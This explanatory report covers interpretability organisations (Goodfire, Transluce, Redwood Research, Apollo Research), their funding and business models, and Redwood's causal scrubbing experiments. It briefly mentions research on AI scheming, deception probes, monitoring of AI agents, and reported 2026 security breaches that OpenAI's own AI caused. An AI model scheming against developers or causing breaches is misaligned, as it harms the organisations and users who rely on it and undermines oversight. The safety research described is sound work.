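# Interpretability Startups and Nonprofits: Goodfire, Transluce, Redwood Research and Apollo Research

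## Interpretability and the organisations built on it

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs, based on its internal workings as well as its behaviour. A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, combines the results and passes a number on. Engineers write a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training data, but no one writes the steps that the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to recover those steps by reverse-engineering the network's computation into parts a person can understand.

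Most interpretability research takes place in universities and large AI companies. Since 2021, a few independent organisations have also based some or all of their work on it, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Redwood and Apollo have since turned to other work. Goodfire's investors have valued the company at more than a billion dollars.

### Why the weights do not explain the network

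Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output, but doing so doesn't explain why the output is right, even when the network is very small. Modular addition, for example, is the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 7 makes 4. A person adds the two numbers and subtracts twelve if the total is too large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Apollo Research assembled from the views of 29 authors, cites a small network that learned modular addition using a different method, based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

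In outline, the network treats numbers as rotations. On a dial with n positions, it represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/n and 2πkb/n, for a few whole numbers k. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then give the angle for a + b. Each candidate answer c gets a score built from terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), and the total is highest where c equals a + b on the dial, because every angle there is a whole number of turns. The weights are just a table of unlabelled decimals, so anyone reading them has to guess the method and then test the guess.

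Sharkey and colleagues divide that work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and check the hypothesis. Most of the field's vocabulary belongs to one of these steps.

An *activation* is a number that a unit inside a network produces while processing an input. Activations change with every input, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends, so researchers look at activations to see what the network is doing in a particular case. They are hard to read directly, and Transluce described them in its founding letter as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers".

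A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a word being the name of a city. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that grows stronger as the property does. Sharkey and colleagues admit that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the term.

In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so overlapping patterns seldom interfere with each other. A well-known possible example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cars and cats. But Nick Cammarata of Goodfire now argues that it responds to a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word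 post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One layer turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and a second layer rebuilds an approximation x̂ from f. Training penalises both the error ‖x − x̂‖² and the amount of activity in f. The approximation loses some of the information in x. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, the model's accuracy at predicting text fell to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

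A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that researchers believe carries out one identifiable task, such as adding angles in the clock example. Researchers usually test this causal claim by *ablation*, which means replacing or removing an internal value to see how the output changes. If the proposed circuit does carry out the task, ablating it should ruin the network's performance on that task, while ablating the rest of the network should do little harm.

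A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to detect a property such as deception. They collect examples labelled as having or lacking the property, record the activations for each, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. A working probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

*Steering* means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, commonly by adding a vector in the direction of some feature. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the operator stops altering the activations.

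All these methods compete with *behavioural evaluation*, which takes less effort and in which testers judge a model by what it outputs or does, without looking inside it. This method needs no theory of features and works on models whose weights the tester cannot see, so an interpretability group has to show what its tools add.

### Four organisations

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, first set out to train a language model to continue stories without describing injuries (Shlegeris, 2021, *Redwood Research's current project*). This was not interpretability in the strict sense, but interpretability became a large part of the programme soon afterwards. The group now studies how to manage AI systems that might purposefully act against their developers' interests, according to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*.

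When Apollo Research launched in London, its agenda combined interpretability and behavioural evaluation, both aimed at detecting deception in AI models (Apollo Research, 2023). The interpretability research included work on superposition. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* now lists a science of scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), advice to governments, and a tool that monitors AI agents.

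Transluce started with software that uses AI to explain AI. Its first releases wrote descriptions of neurons automatically, let users inspect and steer features, and searched for prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour. Its work has since widened, and its *Research* page includes investigations of AI agents on the public internet and a mental health evaluation. Transluce still studies model internals, and in August 2026 it published work on "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's activations.

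Goodfire is the only one of the four that still presents interpretability as its central business. Wing, a venture firm that invested in Goodfire, says the company was founded in 2024. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described a first product that would let developers inspect a model's internal processes and edit its behaviour. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a broader platform for shaping and monitoring models, and a second line of work extracting scientific knowledge from models of biological data.

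| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | First agenda | Main activity now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nonprofit | Applied alignment research; interpretability soon after | Managing risks from AI systems that act against their developers |
| Apollo Research | May 2023 (launch) | Fiscally sponsored project at first; public benefit corporation since 2026 | Interpretability and behavioural evaluation, to detect deception | Research on scheming, policy advice, agent monitoring |
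| Transluce | October 2024 (launch) | Nonprofit | Open, AI-driven tools for understanding models | Incident investigations, evaluations, training models for oversight |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation with venture investors | Tools to debug and edit models from the inside | Platform for model design; scientific discovery; basic research |

### Whom they answer to and what they must earn

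A nonprofit has no owners. In the United States, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code may not distribute profits to insiders, and its board must serve the stated purpose. The charity doesn't have to sell anything, but it must keep persuading donors to give. It can depend heavily on one of them. According to an entry on the EA Forum, by July 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy had given Redwood about seven times as much as its other listed funder. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* rules out money that gives a funder editorial control. It also discloses that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, giving from their personal holdings, supplied 38% of the group's revenue in 2025.

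Nonprofits may charge for their work. FAR.AI, another AI safety nonprofit, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it bills companies for consulting to avoid subsidising them.

A fiscally sponsored project is a team that operates under an existing charity. The sponsor receives the donations, holds the accounts and carries the legal responsibility, so the team can raise tax-deductible money before it has its own charity. Apollo worked this way under Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit. The arrangement makes a project's finances harder to trace, because the money passes through the sponsor's books. It also means the project has no shares to sell to investors.

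A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many American startups incorporate, a PBC's directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue if directors fail to do this, so the public cannot enforce the duty directly. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three, despite their quite different structures, put money first when it conflicts with their mission. Much of the argument rests on the enormous cost of training frontier models, so the conclusion applies only partly to a company that mostly studies models and needs far less capital.

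Apollo tried to guard against that drift when it converted. It reserved one of its three board seats, and a sixth seat if the board grows that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first (Apollo Research, 2026). It also bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price an outside firm assessed.

"Venture-backed" describes a company's funding, and a PBC can be venture-backed, as Goodfire and Apollo both are. Venture investors buy shares in the hope of selling them for much more, through a takeover or a stock-market listing. They will tolerate years of losses, but they need growth, or at least a story about growth that the next investor will believe. A modest, steady consultancy would disappoint them even if it covered its costs.

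Investors fund startups in rounds. According to MicroVentures, an investment platform, a seed round pays for a company to work out its product, market and users. Series A helps it develop a business model or widen distribution, and Series B typically funds expansion. These are conventions, and a company whose main asset is its research team can reach Series B while its product is still changing.

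Goodfire's Series B raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. A valuation is the price for the whole company implied by what investors in a round pay for their share, so a few buyers of a small share set Goodfire's. StartEngine's *Private Market Glossary* defines the post-money valuation as the value before the round plus the new capital, and this figure determines the new investors' share. If $1.25 billion is the post-money valuation, they bought 12% of Goodfire; if it is the value before the round, they bought about 10.7%.

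### Two questions, and the evidence on them

The histories of these groups raise the questions of whether interpretability can support a market and why some of the groups stopped working on it. A market would require customers to pay repeatedly for results that depend on looking inside a model and that cheaper methods do not deliver.

Funding records give precise dates and sums, but they measure expectations. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* is evidence that OpenAI took an interest in Goodfire during a summer of security breaches, but a buyer in that position may want the researchers more than the product. Open Philanthropy gave Apollo general support for evaluations, interpretability and governance together, so the grant doesn't show how much the funder valued interpretability alone.

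Controlled experiments are the most direct evidence of whether the methods work. An ablation test can refute a proposed circuit, and the GPT-4 result above measures how much a sparse autoencoder loses. Neither is evidence of demand. A disappointing experiment gives a group a reason to leave, but it doesn't prove that the group left for that reason.

Customer results come closest to showing whether interpretability has a market. Goodfire reports that training based on interpretability halved a language model's rate of hallucination (invented statements). This result matters commercially only if ordinary training at the same cost would have done worse, and vendors choose which successes to publish. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in its disputed research on how readable neurons are. Other researchers can check such claims on models with public weights, but even correct findings may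 not attract customers.

The organisations' own explanations are the most direct evidence of their motives, but the people giving them also have donors, recruits or investors to persuade. Apollo attributed its conversion to growing demand for its safety research and evaluations; the word "interpretability" does not appear in its announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical problems. A team inside a large company does not depend on grants or on finding its own customers, so financial pressure on small organisations is unlikely to be the only reason for such changes.

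The last kind of evidence is the terms on which AI developers admit outsiders. In an embedded assessment, outside researchers work inside a developer with access to internal models and records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment. The terms of such a pilot show how much a developer will open to scrutiny and who pays for it. They are less informative about the demand for interpretability, because Transluce has agreed to examine OpenAI's internal evaluations of how its models behave.

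## The funding record: venture rounds, grants and a possible sale

Investors put about $207 million into Goodfire in the eighteen months to February 2026, roughly seven times the total of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants to Redwood and Apollo. OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire did not disclose its earnings in any of its three funding announcements.

### Goodfire's three rounds

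Deng announced the seed round in August 2024. Goodfire announced its Series A eight months later in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and the Series B followed less than ten months after that. Goodfire gave a valuation only for the Series B. The Series A valuation below comes from a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture firm. It deserves some caution because the same profile dates Goodfire's first partnerships to before 2024, when the company did not yet exist.

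| Round | Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Other investors Goodfire named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 August 2024 | $7 million | Not given | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures, Mythos Ventures, Bluebirds Capital |
| Series A | 17 April 2025 | $50 million | $200 million (Contrary Research) | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons |
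| Series B | 5 February 2026 | $150 million | $1.25 billion | B Capital | Juniper, DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, South Park Commons, Wing, Eric Schmidt |

Bloomberg put Goodfire's total funding slightly higher, at $209 million, according to Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*. Unannounced investments may explain the difference. In August 2025, Contrary Research had already counted $57.2 million, while the two rounds announced by then came to $57 million.

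If the $200 million figure is right, the price of a Goodfire share rose about fivefold between the Series A and the Series B. That is less than the 6.25-fold rise in the company's valuation, because new money raises a company's value without raising the value of its existing shares. If both valuations are post-money, the company went from $200 million just after the Series A to $1.1 billion just before the Series B ($1.25 billion less the new $150 million), an increase by a factor of 5.5. If both are pre-money, it went from $250 million to $1.25 billion, a factor of 5.

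B Capital, which led the Series B, had already bought shares in the Series A, and Lightspeed, Menlo and South Park Commons took part in all three rounds. Existing shareholders know a company's accounts better than outsiders do, so their willingness to pay more is some evidence that the company is worth more. But a higher price also raises the paper value of the shares they already hold. *Goodfire* (Chowdhry, 2026) lists DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as new investors. They had no earlier stake to mark up, so their participation is a better check on the price.

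Goodfire's product changed from round to round. The seed round financed tools for debugging and editing models. By the Series A, the product was Ember, a hosted service that let customers search for features inside an open-weight model and turn them up or down. By the Series B, Goodfire was selling a "model design environment" and putting more effort into training. Investors who stay through changes like these are probably backing a team and a field of research more than any one product's sales record.

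Most of the venture money in the record went to Goodfire. According to Contrary Research's profile of Goodfire's competitors, Tilde, another startup that applies sparse autoencoders, had raised $8 million as of August 2025. Wisent, which sells tools for editing a model's activations, had raised between £250,000 and £500,000. Either company may have raised more since.

### Anthropic's two routes into Goodfire

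Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), invested in Goodfire's 2025 Series A. Goodfire did not name Anthropic among its Series B investors, but that list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have bought more shares. Neither Goodfire nor Chowdhry mentions such a purchase.

Anthropic's connection with Goodfire began before the Series A. At the seed stage, Goodfire was one of the first investments of the Anthology Fund, a fund for young AI companies that Menlo Ventures runs with Anthropic. The list of seed investors includes Menlo but not Anthropic. In Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025), partner Deedy Das described Goodfire as the first company to "graduate" from the fund to a full Series A. He did not say how much of the fund's money, if any, came from Anthropic.

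The second route was a purchase of shares in the Series A itself, which Das called Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. The amount is undisclosed, and Goodfire, Menlo and Contrary Research name Anthropic only as a participant. Its stake was probably small, because the whole round bought 20% or 25% of Goodfire, depending on whether the $200 million valuation excludes or includes the new money, and Anthropic shared the round with a lead investor and at least five other firms.

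Menlo and Anthropic had already backed Goodfire together through the fund, so they were not independent judges of the company. Das took his first board seat at Goodfire.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the investment in terms of safety, calling mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer. In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 and mentioned its investments in interpretability startups. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, was among those who commented on drafts of the essay.

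In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over competitors, especially in industries that put a high value on explanations for decisions. His example was mortgage lending, where opaque models can't be used because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. This is one of the more concrete accounts of who might pay for interpretability, but the plan also makes Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder, a possible competitor for the same customers. Contrary Research lists the labs' ability to build their own tools as a main risk to Goodfire's business and cites Anthropic's plans as an example.

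Anthropic had reasons to invest in Goodfire even if the company never found many customers. It could hope that the research would make its own models safer, give it early knowledge of useful methods, or help the field grow. The investment is good evidence that a leading lab thought the research worthwhile in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence of demand than a contract would be.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

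The Information reported that OpenAI had explored acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion. According to the report, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's own AI had caused the summer 2026 security breaches inside and outside the company. Yicai's Chinese news brief *OpenAI据悉曾考虑以超50亿美元收购初创公司Goodfire* (2026) relayed the report on 16 November.

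The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, published the same day, said the talks covered "a possible acquisition or partnership". Also on 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire among four outside groups assessing its models and safeguards. OpenAI could hardly have presented a company it was about to buy as an independent assessor, so a purchase was presumably no longer being considered by then.

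A price of $5 billion would have been four times the February valuation of $1.25 billion. Series B investors would have received 3.6 to 4 times their money, depending on whether that valuation included their own $150 million. Based on Contrary Research's valuation, and ignoring any special share terms or shares issued since, each dollar invested in the Series A would have become roughly $18 to $22. Anthropic invested in that round, so unless it had already sold its stake, OpenAI would have been paying a large sum to a direct competitor.

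The $5 billion figure describes what Goodfire might be worth to one buyer with an urgent problem, and another buyer might not want the company at anything like that price. It is not comparable to the Series B valuation, because OpenAI only considered paying $5 billion, while the Series B investors actually put in $150 million.

It is also unclear what OpenAI wanted from an acquisition. The breaches suggest a practical need for Goodfire's methods, because a company whose models have done something unexpected has reason to look inside them. The two companies discussed a partnership, which could have met that need without a takeover.

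Other details suggest that the interest was in Goodfire's staff. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, who had left OpenAI before joining Goodfire. Menlo Ventures credits Cammarata with starting OpenAI's interpretability team alongside Chris Olah, who is now at Anthropic. Menlo also based the case for its own investment heavily on people. Das named Cammarata, as well as McGrath, who co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team, and Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo. Researchers with this experience are scarce, and Contrary Research warns that large technology companies often hire them away from startups, sometimes through deals made without formally acquiring the company.

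Rivalry with Anthropic could also have motivated OpenAI, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Amodei wrote in his essay that competitors should invest more in interpretability if they did not want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it, and buying Goodfire would have been a quick way to do so. A buyer with this motive would pay partly to keep the researchers from working for someone else, and that part of the price would not reflect customer demand.

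A takeover might even have made it harder to measure demand for interpretability. OpenAI could have kept Goodfire's tools for its own models and stopped selling them. Investors would have made a large profit without anyone learning whether a hospital or a bank would pay for interpretability year after year.

### Grants to Redwood, Apollo and Transluce

Philanthropic grants were smaller. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* records a grant of $1,535,480 in June 2023 to help Apollo start up. The foundation described Apollo as a new organisation that would study how to evaluate whether models are safe, "with a focus on interpretability and detecting whether models are deceptive", and expected it to do some work on AI governance as well.

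Open Philanthropy later granted Apollo $2,178,700 for general support. By then it described Apollo as an organisation that develops evaluations, and listed interpretability after capability evaluations and before governance. The new description matches the direction Apollo was moving in, but does not suggest that the foundation wanted Apollo to give up interpretability.

Redwood received much more. Open Philanthropy made four grants totalling $9,420,000 in 2021, when the organisation was new. In August 2022 it added $10,700,000 to cover 18 months, about $7.1 million a year, and it later gave another $5,300,000. All the grants were for general support. The foundation described Redwood's purpose as research on aligning AI with human interests and did not mention interpretability, so nobody can tell from the grants how much of the $25.4 million went to interpretability work.

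General support leaves the choice of research to the recipient, so Redwood could stop working on interpretability without breaking the terms of its funding, and so could Apollo after its second grant. The grants are compatible with either organisation having left interpretability for scientific reasons, and they show that neither immediately lost the money it already had by leaving. If the foundation had funded specific interpretability projects and then declined to renew them, that would have suggested the funder had lost interest.

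Transluce's early finances are harder to reconstruct. It set a target of $11 million for the year in a fundraising appeal posted about a year after its launch, but did not say how much it had started with. It hoped to raise $2 million of that target through Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. It planned to spend 60% of the money it raised on expanding existing research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget, and 15% on applying its methods to newly released models and urgent public risks.

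Manifund lists five donations to Transluce's project, four of $10,000 and one of $250. The total of $40,250 is about 2% of what Transluce had hoped to raise there. However, larger donors often give directly, and Transluce was seeking most of its money elsewhere, including from the lab employees whose personal gifts made up a large share of its 2025 revenue.

| Organisation | Kind of funding | Sums on record | Total | Stated purpose |
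|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Venture investment, 2024–2026 | $7 million; $50 million; $150 million | $207 million | Interpretability research and products |
| Redwood Research | Open Philanthropy grants, from 2021 | $9.42 million; $10.7 million; $5.3 million | $25.42 million | General support |
| Apollo Research | Open Philanthropy grants, from 2023 | $1.54 million; $2.18 million | $3.71 million | Startup costs; general support |
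| Transluce | Donations and earned income | $11 million target for one year | Launch sum not stated | Tools for AI oversight; evaluations; governance |

The totals for Redwood and Apollo include only Open Philanthropy grants, so Apollo's leaves out the seed round it raised from investors in 2026. Goodfire has still raised much more, even with a generous allowance for other donors. Its Series A alone exceeded the combined $29.1 million in Open Philanthropy grants to Redwood and Apollo shown in the table.

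That difference could have affected where researchers worked on interpretability, even if it didn't cause anyone to abandon the subject. A company with $50 million can offer researchers higher salaries, more computing power and shares. Sharkey had moved from Apollo to Goodfire by the time of the Series A. The move alone doesn't establish his motive, but when an organisation leaves a field, some of its researchers may continue the work elsewhere.

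### From investment to revenue

Venture investors can value a company at more than a billion dollars while believing that it will probably fail. If, to use invented figures, they gave Goodfire a 10% chance of becoming worth $50 billion and a 90% chance of becoming worthless, its expected future value would be 0.1 × $50 billion, or $5 billion. Investors who wanted to quadruple their money on average, to make up for the risk and the wait, would then value the company at $1.25 billion today.

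The investors' public statements were forecasts. Das argued that AI models will be everywhere and that people will not accept being governed by systems they cannot inspect. Nnamdi Iregbulem of Lightspeed predicted at the seed stage that Goodfire's tools would become a basic part of AI development. The only revenue figure in Das's article is for the previous company of Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho. That company made recruiting software and passed $10 million in annual recurring revenue.

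Contrary Research cites a forecast that sales of "explainable AI" will grow from about $10 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2030. It puts Goodfire's work in a category that also includes software for auditing whether decisions are fair and tracing how a system made them. A bank can buy such software without anyone reverse-engineering a neural network, so the forecast does not distinguish demand for Goodfire's methods from demand for simpler ones.

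Contrary Research reported that in 2025 Goodfire charged for Ember by the token, the unit of text (often a word or part of one) that a language model processes. A million tokens cost $0.35 with a small version of Meta's Llama model and $1.90 with a large one. Each customer organisation could process at most 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer that ran the larger model at that limit nonstop for a year would use about 26.3 billion tokens and pay just under $50,000. Goodfire would have needed about 200 such customers to bring in $10 million a year at those rates.

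Real customers would have used far less, though Goodfire may have negotiated higher limits with some of them. Contrary Research also reported that Ember's token use was nearly tripling every month. Without a starting figure, it is hard to estimate income from that rate, and the growth could not have lasted long, since tripling every month for a year would be a more than 500,000-fold increase. Many of the users were researchers. Before Ember's launch, more than 200 people in 15 countries had tried Goodfire's tools at a hackathon, which is a good way to publicize a method but doesn't necessarily bring in paying customers.

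Transluce, although a nonprofit, has disclosed more about its earnings than Goodfire. It said that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to turn that income into a sustainable business. At that proportion, if Transluce met its $11 million target for a year, it would earn about $2.2 million if the target includes earnings, or $2.75 million if it doesn't. These figures don't show how much of the income depends on looking inside models. Transluce works as a contractor to the European Union's AI Office, and its most widely used product, Docent, analyses records of what AI agents do.

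By the time of its Series B, Goodfire no longer presented itself mainly as a seller of tokens. It invited "a few select design partners" to work with it on custom models and described its approach to customers as deep and selective. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) names Prima Mente, a healthcare AI startup, as one of Goodfire's first customers. One such contract can bring in more money than Ember could from a hundred users. This kind of business is also harder to judge from outside, because a "partner" may pay all or part of the cost of the work, or contribute only data and a well-known name. Goodfire has named several partners but has not said which arrangement applies to them.

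## Controlled tests at Redwood Research: causal scrubbing

Checking whether an explanation of a neural network is correct takes experiments, and in 2022 researchers at Redwood Research thought that the interpretability field lacked a reliable way to run them. A researcher could study a network's activations, notice a pattern that resembled a sensible algorithm, and draw a diagram of it. The diagram might show what the network really does, or it might be a plausible account that fits a few examples.

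Most interpretability papers included a test, often an ablation. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Lawrence Chan and seven colleagues criticised these tests as ad hoc. Each team designed its own, and outsiders had to understand both the explanation and the network to judge the result. Chan's team wanted a test that a computer could derive from the explanation.

### How causal scrubbing works

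A computation graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node is a step and each arrow carries the result of one step to another. Causal scrubbing uses one graph to represent the network and a simpler one, called the interpretation, whose nodes a person can understand, such as "the first number is greater than 3". The researcher maps each node of the interpretation onto a node of the network, proposing that the network node's activation represents the fact stated in the interpretation's node. Any part of the network left out of the mapping should be irrelevant to the behaviour being studied.

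These proposals can be tested by swapping activations between inputs. If a unit's activation represents only whether the first number is greater than 3, replacing it with that unit's activation from any other input whose first number is also above 3 should not hurt the network's performance. If a unit is irrelevant, its activation from any input should work equally well. Causal scrubbing makes as many of the permitted swaps as possible at once and measures how much performance drops.

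Redwood's introductory example is a small network that takes three numbers and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, unit A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second number, unit D is true if either check succeeds, and unit C and the third number are irrelevant. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output. Some of the inputs below are invented to complete the example.

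1. Pick a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true".
2. The output depends on D, which should be true for the reference input. Pick another input for which D should be true, say (8, 0, 4).
3. D depends on A and B. For A, pick an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). For B, pick one that agrees with it about the second number, such as (2, 3, 9). For the irrelevant unit C, pick any input.
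4. Run A with 6 as its first number and with second and third numbers from an unrelated input. Run B with 3 as its second number and the other two from an unrelated input.
5. Pass the resulting activations to D and compare the network's answer with the right answer for the reference input.

In a deeper network, the procedure repeats the matching at every level until it reaches the inputs. The network then runs on a mix of different inputs that share only the features that matter under the hypothesis. In the example, A should still detect a number greater than 3, so the answer should still be "true". If A also used the third number, the unrelated values would sometimes make the answer wrong.

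Other researchers usually ablated a unit by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Chan's team preferred to replace it with the unit's activation on another input, a method they called resampling ablation. A zero or an average may be a value that the unit never produces in normal use, and it can have unpredictable effects on the rest of the network. Resampled activations have the usual range and variation but contain no information about the current input.

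The score depends on the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Researchers compare the loss after scrubbing with the loss of the intact network and with a baseline, such as the loss when they shuffle the network's answers among the inputs:

share of performance recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

If the baseline loss is 3.0, the scrubbed loss is 1.5 and the intact network's loss is 1.0, the loss recovered is (3.0 − 1.5) / (3.0 − 1.0), or 75%. This percentage can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is best suited to comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour.

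### Balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a small three-layer transformer, a type of network used in modern language models. The network classified strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing parentheses and, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The network correctly classified 99.99% of the random test strings.

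The team had already analyzed this network by hand and explained it informally in terms of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input. Two heads seemed to compare the numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a third seemed to check the nesting depth at every position. This hypothesis recovered 88% of the performance. The score rose to 93% when the team added that the first two heads also check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis.

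The team then tried to explain how these heads get their information. An earlier head appeared to compute the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the depth | 0.52 | 88% |
| As above, but the two heads also check the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% |
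| 93% hypothesis, plus how the two heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% |
| 93% hypothesis, plus how the third head checks each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| As above, with a better description of the earlier head | 0.68 | 84% |
| Full account of all three heads | 1.22 | 72% |

The score generally fell as the explanation became more detailed, because a more detailed hypothesis permits more swaps, which expose more mistakes. Redwood Research concluded that the full explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, either missing some of the paths that information takes or misidentifying some of the features the network uses.

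These percentages are less impressive than they seem, because a constant guess would score well above the full account. About 26% of the test strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. Against Redwood's baseline of 4.30, that is a score of 87%. Redwood's researchers acknowledged that a constant guess had a lower loss, but argued that the explanation was still meaningful because the scrubbed network remained very confident, and confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. The scrubbed network's accuracy partly supports their argument. It classified 82% of the strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would have been right about 74% of the time.

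### Induction heads

The other main application was to an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads each. Models like this can continue a repeated pattern, such as predicting "ley" after "Durs" if "Dursley" appeared earlier in the text. Heads that help with such predictions are called induction heads, and there was already a standard account of how they work. In that account, a head in the first layer labels each token with the one before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the token that followed the earlier "urs" and copies it.

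*Causal Scrubbing Results on Induction Heads* describes how Redwood's researchers measured what these heads contribute. They chose tokens after which induction tends to be useful and gave the two induction heads activations from an unrelated text. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are shares of that 0.053 increase, so they aren't comparable with the parentheses scores, which had a different baseline.

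An attention head forms a query at the current position and compares it with a key at each earlier position. The closer the match, the more of that position's value the head copies. According to the standard account, the query and value depend only on the tokens themselves, and the key depends only on the head that labels each token with its predecessor. The researchers tested these three claims separately and then together.

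| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the query and key use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads intact when forming the query and key | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
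| Returns to the 76% hypothesis, but treats three of those heads as reading only the current token when forming the query | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account explained only about a third of the effect. Some of the researchers who developed it guessed roughly the right figure when Redwood described the experiment to them, so they already knew it was a simplification. The experiment also revealed details the account had left out. For example, three of the first-layer heads often attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has almost the same effect as attending to the token itself.

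Redwood's researchers preferred the final hypothesis to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific about what those three heads do. Leaving a head intact keeps the score from dropping but doesn't explain what the head does. Leaving the whole network intact would recover 100% and explain nothing, so a score is informative only alongside a measure of how much the hypothesis explains, which Redwood did not have.

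### A circuit in GPT-2 small

Redwood also studied a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which inspired causal scrubbing, examined how the model completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John going to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 test sentences.

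A simple method would be to list all the names in the sentence, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The team found 26 heads that appear to do roughly this. Some detect that "John" is repeated and pass on its earlier position. Others use that information to reduce attention to "John". The last group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

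The team found these heads by working backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. They replaced one head's activation with its activation on a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along selected routes through the network. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell, that route was important. They then tested the proposed role of each group. When they simulated a name mover head attending fully to a name, the name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

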